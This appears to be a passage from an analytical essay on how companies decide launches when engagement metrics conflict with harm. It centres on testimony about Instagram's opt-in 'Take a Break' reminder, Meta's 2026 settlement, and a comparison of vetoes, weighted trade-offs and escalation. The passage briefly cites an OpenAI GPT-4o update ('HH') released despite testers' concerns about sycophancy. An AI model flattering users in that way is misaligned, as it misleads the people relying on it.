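Instagram's "Take a Break" feature prompts people to pause for ten minutes after they have scrolled for a set time. When Instagram introduced it in 2021, users had to turn it on. In August 2026, the former Meta data scientist George Volichenko testified about the feature in a federal trial in Oakland, where four states accused Meta of designing its apps to addict children.

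Volichenko worked on Instagram's mental well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his team found fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had turned on the Take a Break tool and then taken the break. A later review put the figure at 0.2%. Internal documents shown to Mosseri, the head of Instagram, put it at 1.8%, according to *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less than hoped* (Stanciuc, 2026). The higher figure may include people who turned the tool on but never took a break.

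Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers. In testimony quoted by ABC7's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026), he said the team did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". These metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's products. He also described a fear that the change would cause large declines, which several levels of leadership would have to explain to their superiors.

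The default strongly affected how much the reminder could reduce teenagers' total time on Instagram. Suppose the reminder cuts each user's time by 10%. If 0.2% of teenagers use it, teenagers' total time falls by 0.02%, too little to notice. When hiding like counts was the default, 35% of people left them hidden. If the same share of teenagers kept the reminder, their total time would fall by 3.5%. The reminder did not harm the core metrics because almost nobody used it, but this also limited how many teenagers it could help.

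Meta's lawyers argued that even 0.2% represents hundreds of thousands of teenagers, as Europa Press' *Meta evitó activar por defecto una protección para adolescentes en Instagram* (2026) reports. That figure implies that Instagram had at least 100 million teenage users, nearly all of whom were not using the tool. Mosseri testified that the feature "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". He objected to the focus on one feature out of many, and said that the company improves such features over time. The reminder has been on by default for teenagers since Meta launched separate teen accounts in 2024.

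According to Volichenko, Instagram refused to make the reminder a default because it expected usage to fall. Reports of his testimony describe a fear of large declines and do not mention an experiment that had measured them. Meta could instead have argued that nobody had shown that a default reminder would make teenagers better off, which is a reasonable ground for refusing to adopt a safeguard. People can dismiss a prompt, and an ineffective one only annoys them.

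Meta's public account of the feature was misleading. In 2021, the company reported that more than 90% of teenagers who turned it on kept it on, but that figure doesn't measure how many turned it on. Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed the low take-up to parents or the public.

The trial ended without a verdict when Meta agreed to settle on 26 August, the day after Mosseri began testifying. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) values the settlement at $17 billion. Meta (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion, about 30% of which depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making payments of their own. Teenagers will get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, a two-hour daily limit that they need a parent's permission to turn off, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Like counts will be hidden by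 default, as in the version of Project Daisy that Instagram chose not to launch.

Meta's announcement contains a better defence of its earlier caution than its lawyers gave in court. The company argues that when one app restricts teenagers, they move to another. If so, Instagram would lose users without reducing the time they spend on their phones. An experiment on Instagram alone can't test this, because Instagram's logs don't record time spent on TikTok.

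### Vetoes, weights and escalation

A company needs a rule for when its metrics conflict or its staff disagree. It can give one metric or team a veto, assign a weight to each kind of harm, or leave the decision to a senior person. Each approach would have handled these cases differently.

A fixed veto is hard to dismiss after the results arrive, but its effect depends on which people or metrics can block a launch. OpenAI had no sycophancy metric that could have blocked HH. At Facebook and Instagram, engagement had something close to a veto. Vetoes also favour the current product, because they apply only to changes and not to the harm the product already does. If both harm and engagement have a veto, a change that reduces harm can launch only if it doesn't reduce engagement. Facebook's weaker demotion met that condition.

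With a weighted trade-off, the company launches a change if

engagement gain − w × increase in harm > 0

where w is the amount of engagement it would give up to avoid one unit of harm. For a change that reduces harm, the second term becomes a benefit that can outweigh a loss of engagement. Like setting a guardrail margin, choosing w makes managers state a price that their decisions otherwise only imply. If revenue and social comparison had been the only considerations in Project Daisy, Instagram's choice of an off-by-default setting implied that it valued the reduction in comparison at less than 1% of revenue.

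Weights also make better use of uncertain evidence. If a survey finds that well-being fell by 0.03 standard deviations, give or take 0.04, an inferiority test will not flag it. A weighted rule counts the estimated loss, although the estimate will sometimes be wrong. But a harm that nobody has measured can't enter the formula, so a weighted rule would not have stopped HH. Managers under pressure to meet an engagement target can also choose a small w.

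Of the three, only escalation to a person can take account of a tester's feeling that something is wrong. OpenAI escalated the decision on HH, and the people in charge sided with the metrics. The outcome depends on what the decision-maker will have to answer for. According to Volichenko, managers at Instagram expected to have to explain a fall in usage, but he didn't describe anyone having to explain why so few teenagers took breaks.

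The decision-maker also has to receive the evidence. According to Europa Press, it emerged at the Oakland trial that a company lawyer had asked staff to remove statistics from a 2023 presentation to limit Mosseri's exposure to them. The statistics covered how often teenagers saw content that Meta considered unsuitable to recommend to them. Mosseri said he had not known about this and did not encourage his team to hide anything. Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, testified that staff were later allowed to present the data orally, and that this helped bring about the separate teen accounts.

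| Case | Fixed veto | Weighted trade-off | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (HH) | Would have stopped it if the testers had held the veto | No change, because sycophancy had no score | OpenAI did this and launched |
| Facebook's "bad for the world" test | A veto for sessions would block the stronger version | Could have allowed the stronger version at a stated cost in sessions | Could have allowed it if the person had no engagement target |
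| Instagram's break reminder | A veto for core metrics would keep it opt-in | Could have made it the default if Instagram valued the benefit enough | Managers refused |

For a case like HH, a temporary veto would probably have been best. Testers could delay a launch for a few weeks while someone investigated their concern, but not cancel it. OpenAI was already working on a sycophancy test, so it could have finished the test and run it on HH. If testers delayed one major update in five, OpenAI would have had about one delay a year at its pace of release. Users would have kept the existing model during the delay.

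Safety changes need a different rule, because the harm continues during any delay. A company could agree in advance to lose up to a set amount of engagement, say 1%, for any change that clearly reduces a serious harm. It would still have to show that the change worked, which it could do with a small holdout. If the holdout is too large, it can leave millions of people unprotected, as happened with TikTok's control group.

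The Meta settlement takes some of these choices away from the company. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge signed it as a consent judgment the same day, giving Meta six months to make the product changes. Most of the terms will last for ten years, so Meta will no longer be able to remove a prompt just because usage falls or, presumably, because the prompt turns out to do nothing. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance each year for five years, but compliance is easier to establish than whether teenagers are better off. Meta could help to establish whether they are by introducing the changes in random order during the six months, so that teenagers who received them early could be compared with those still waiting. Nobody would have to wait longer than the judgment allows.
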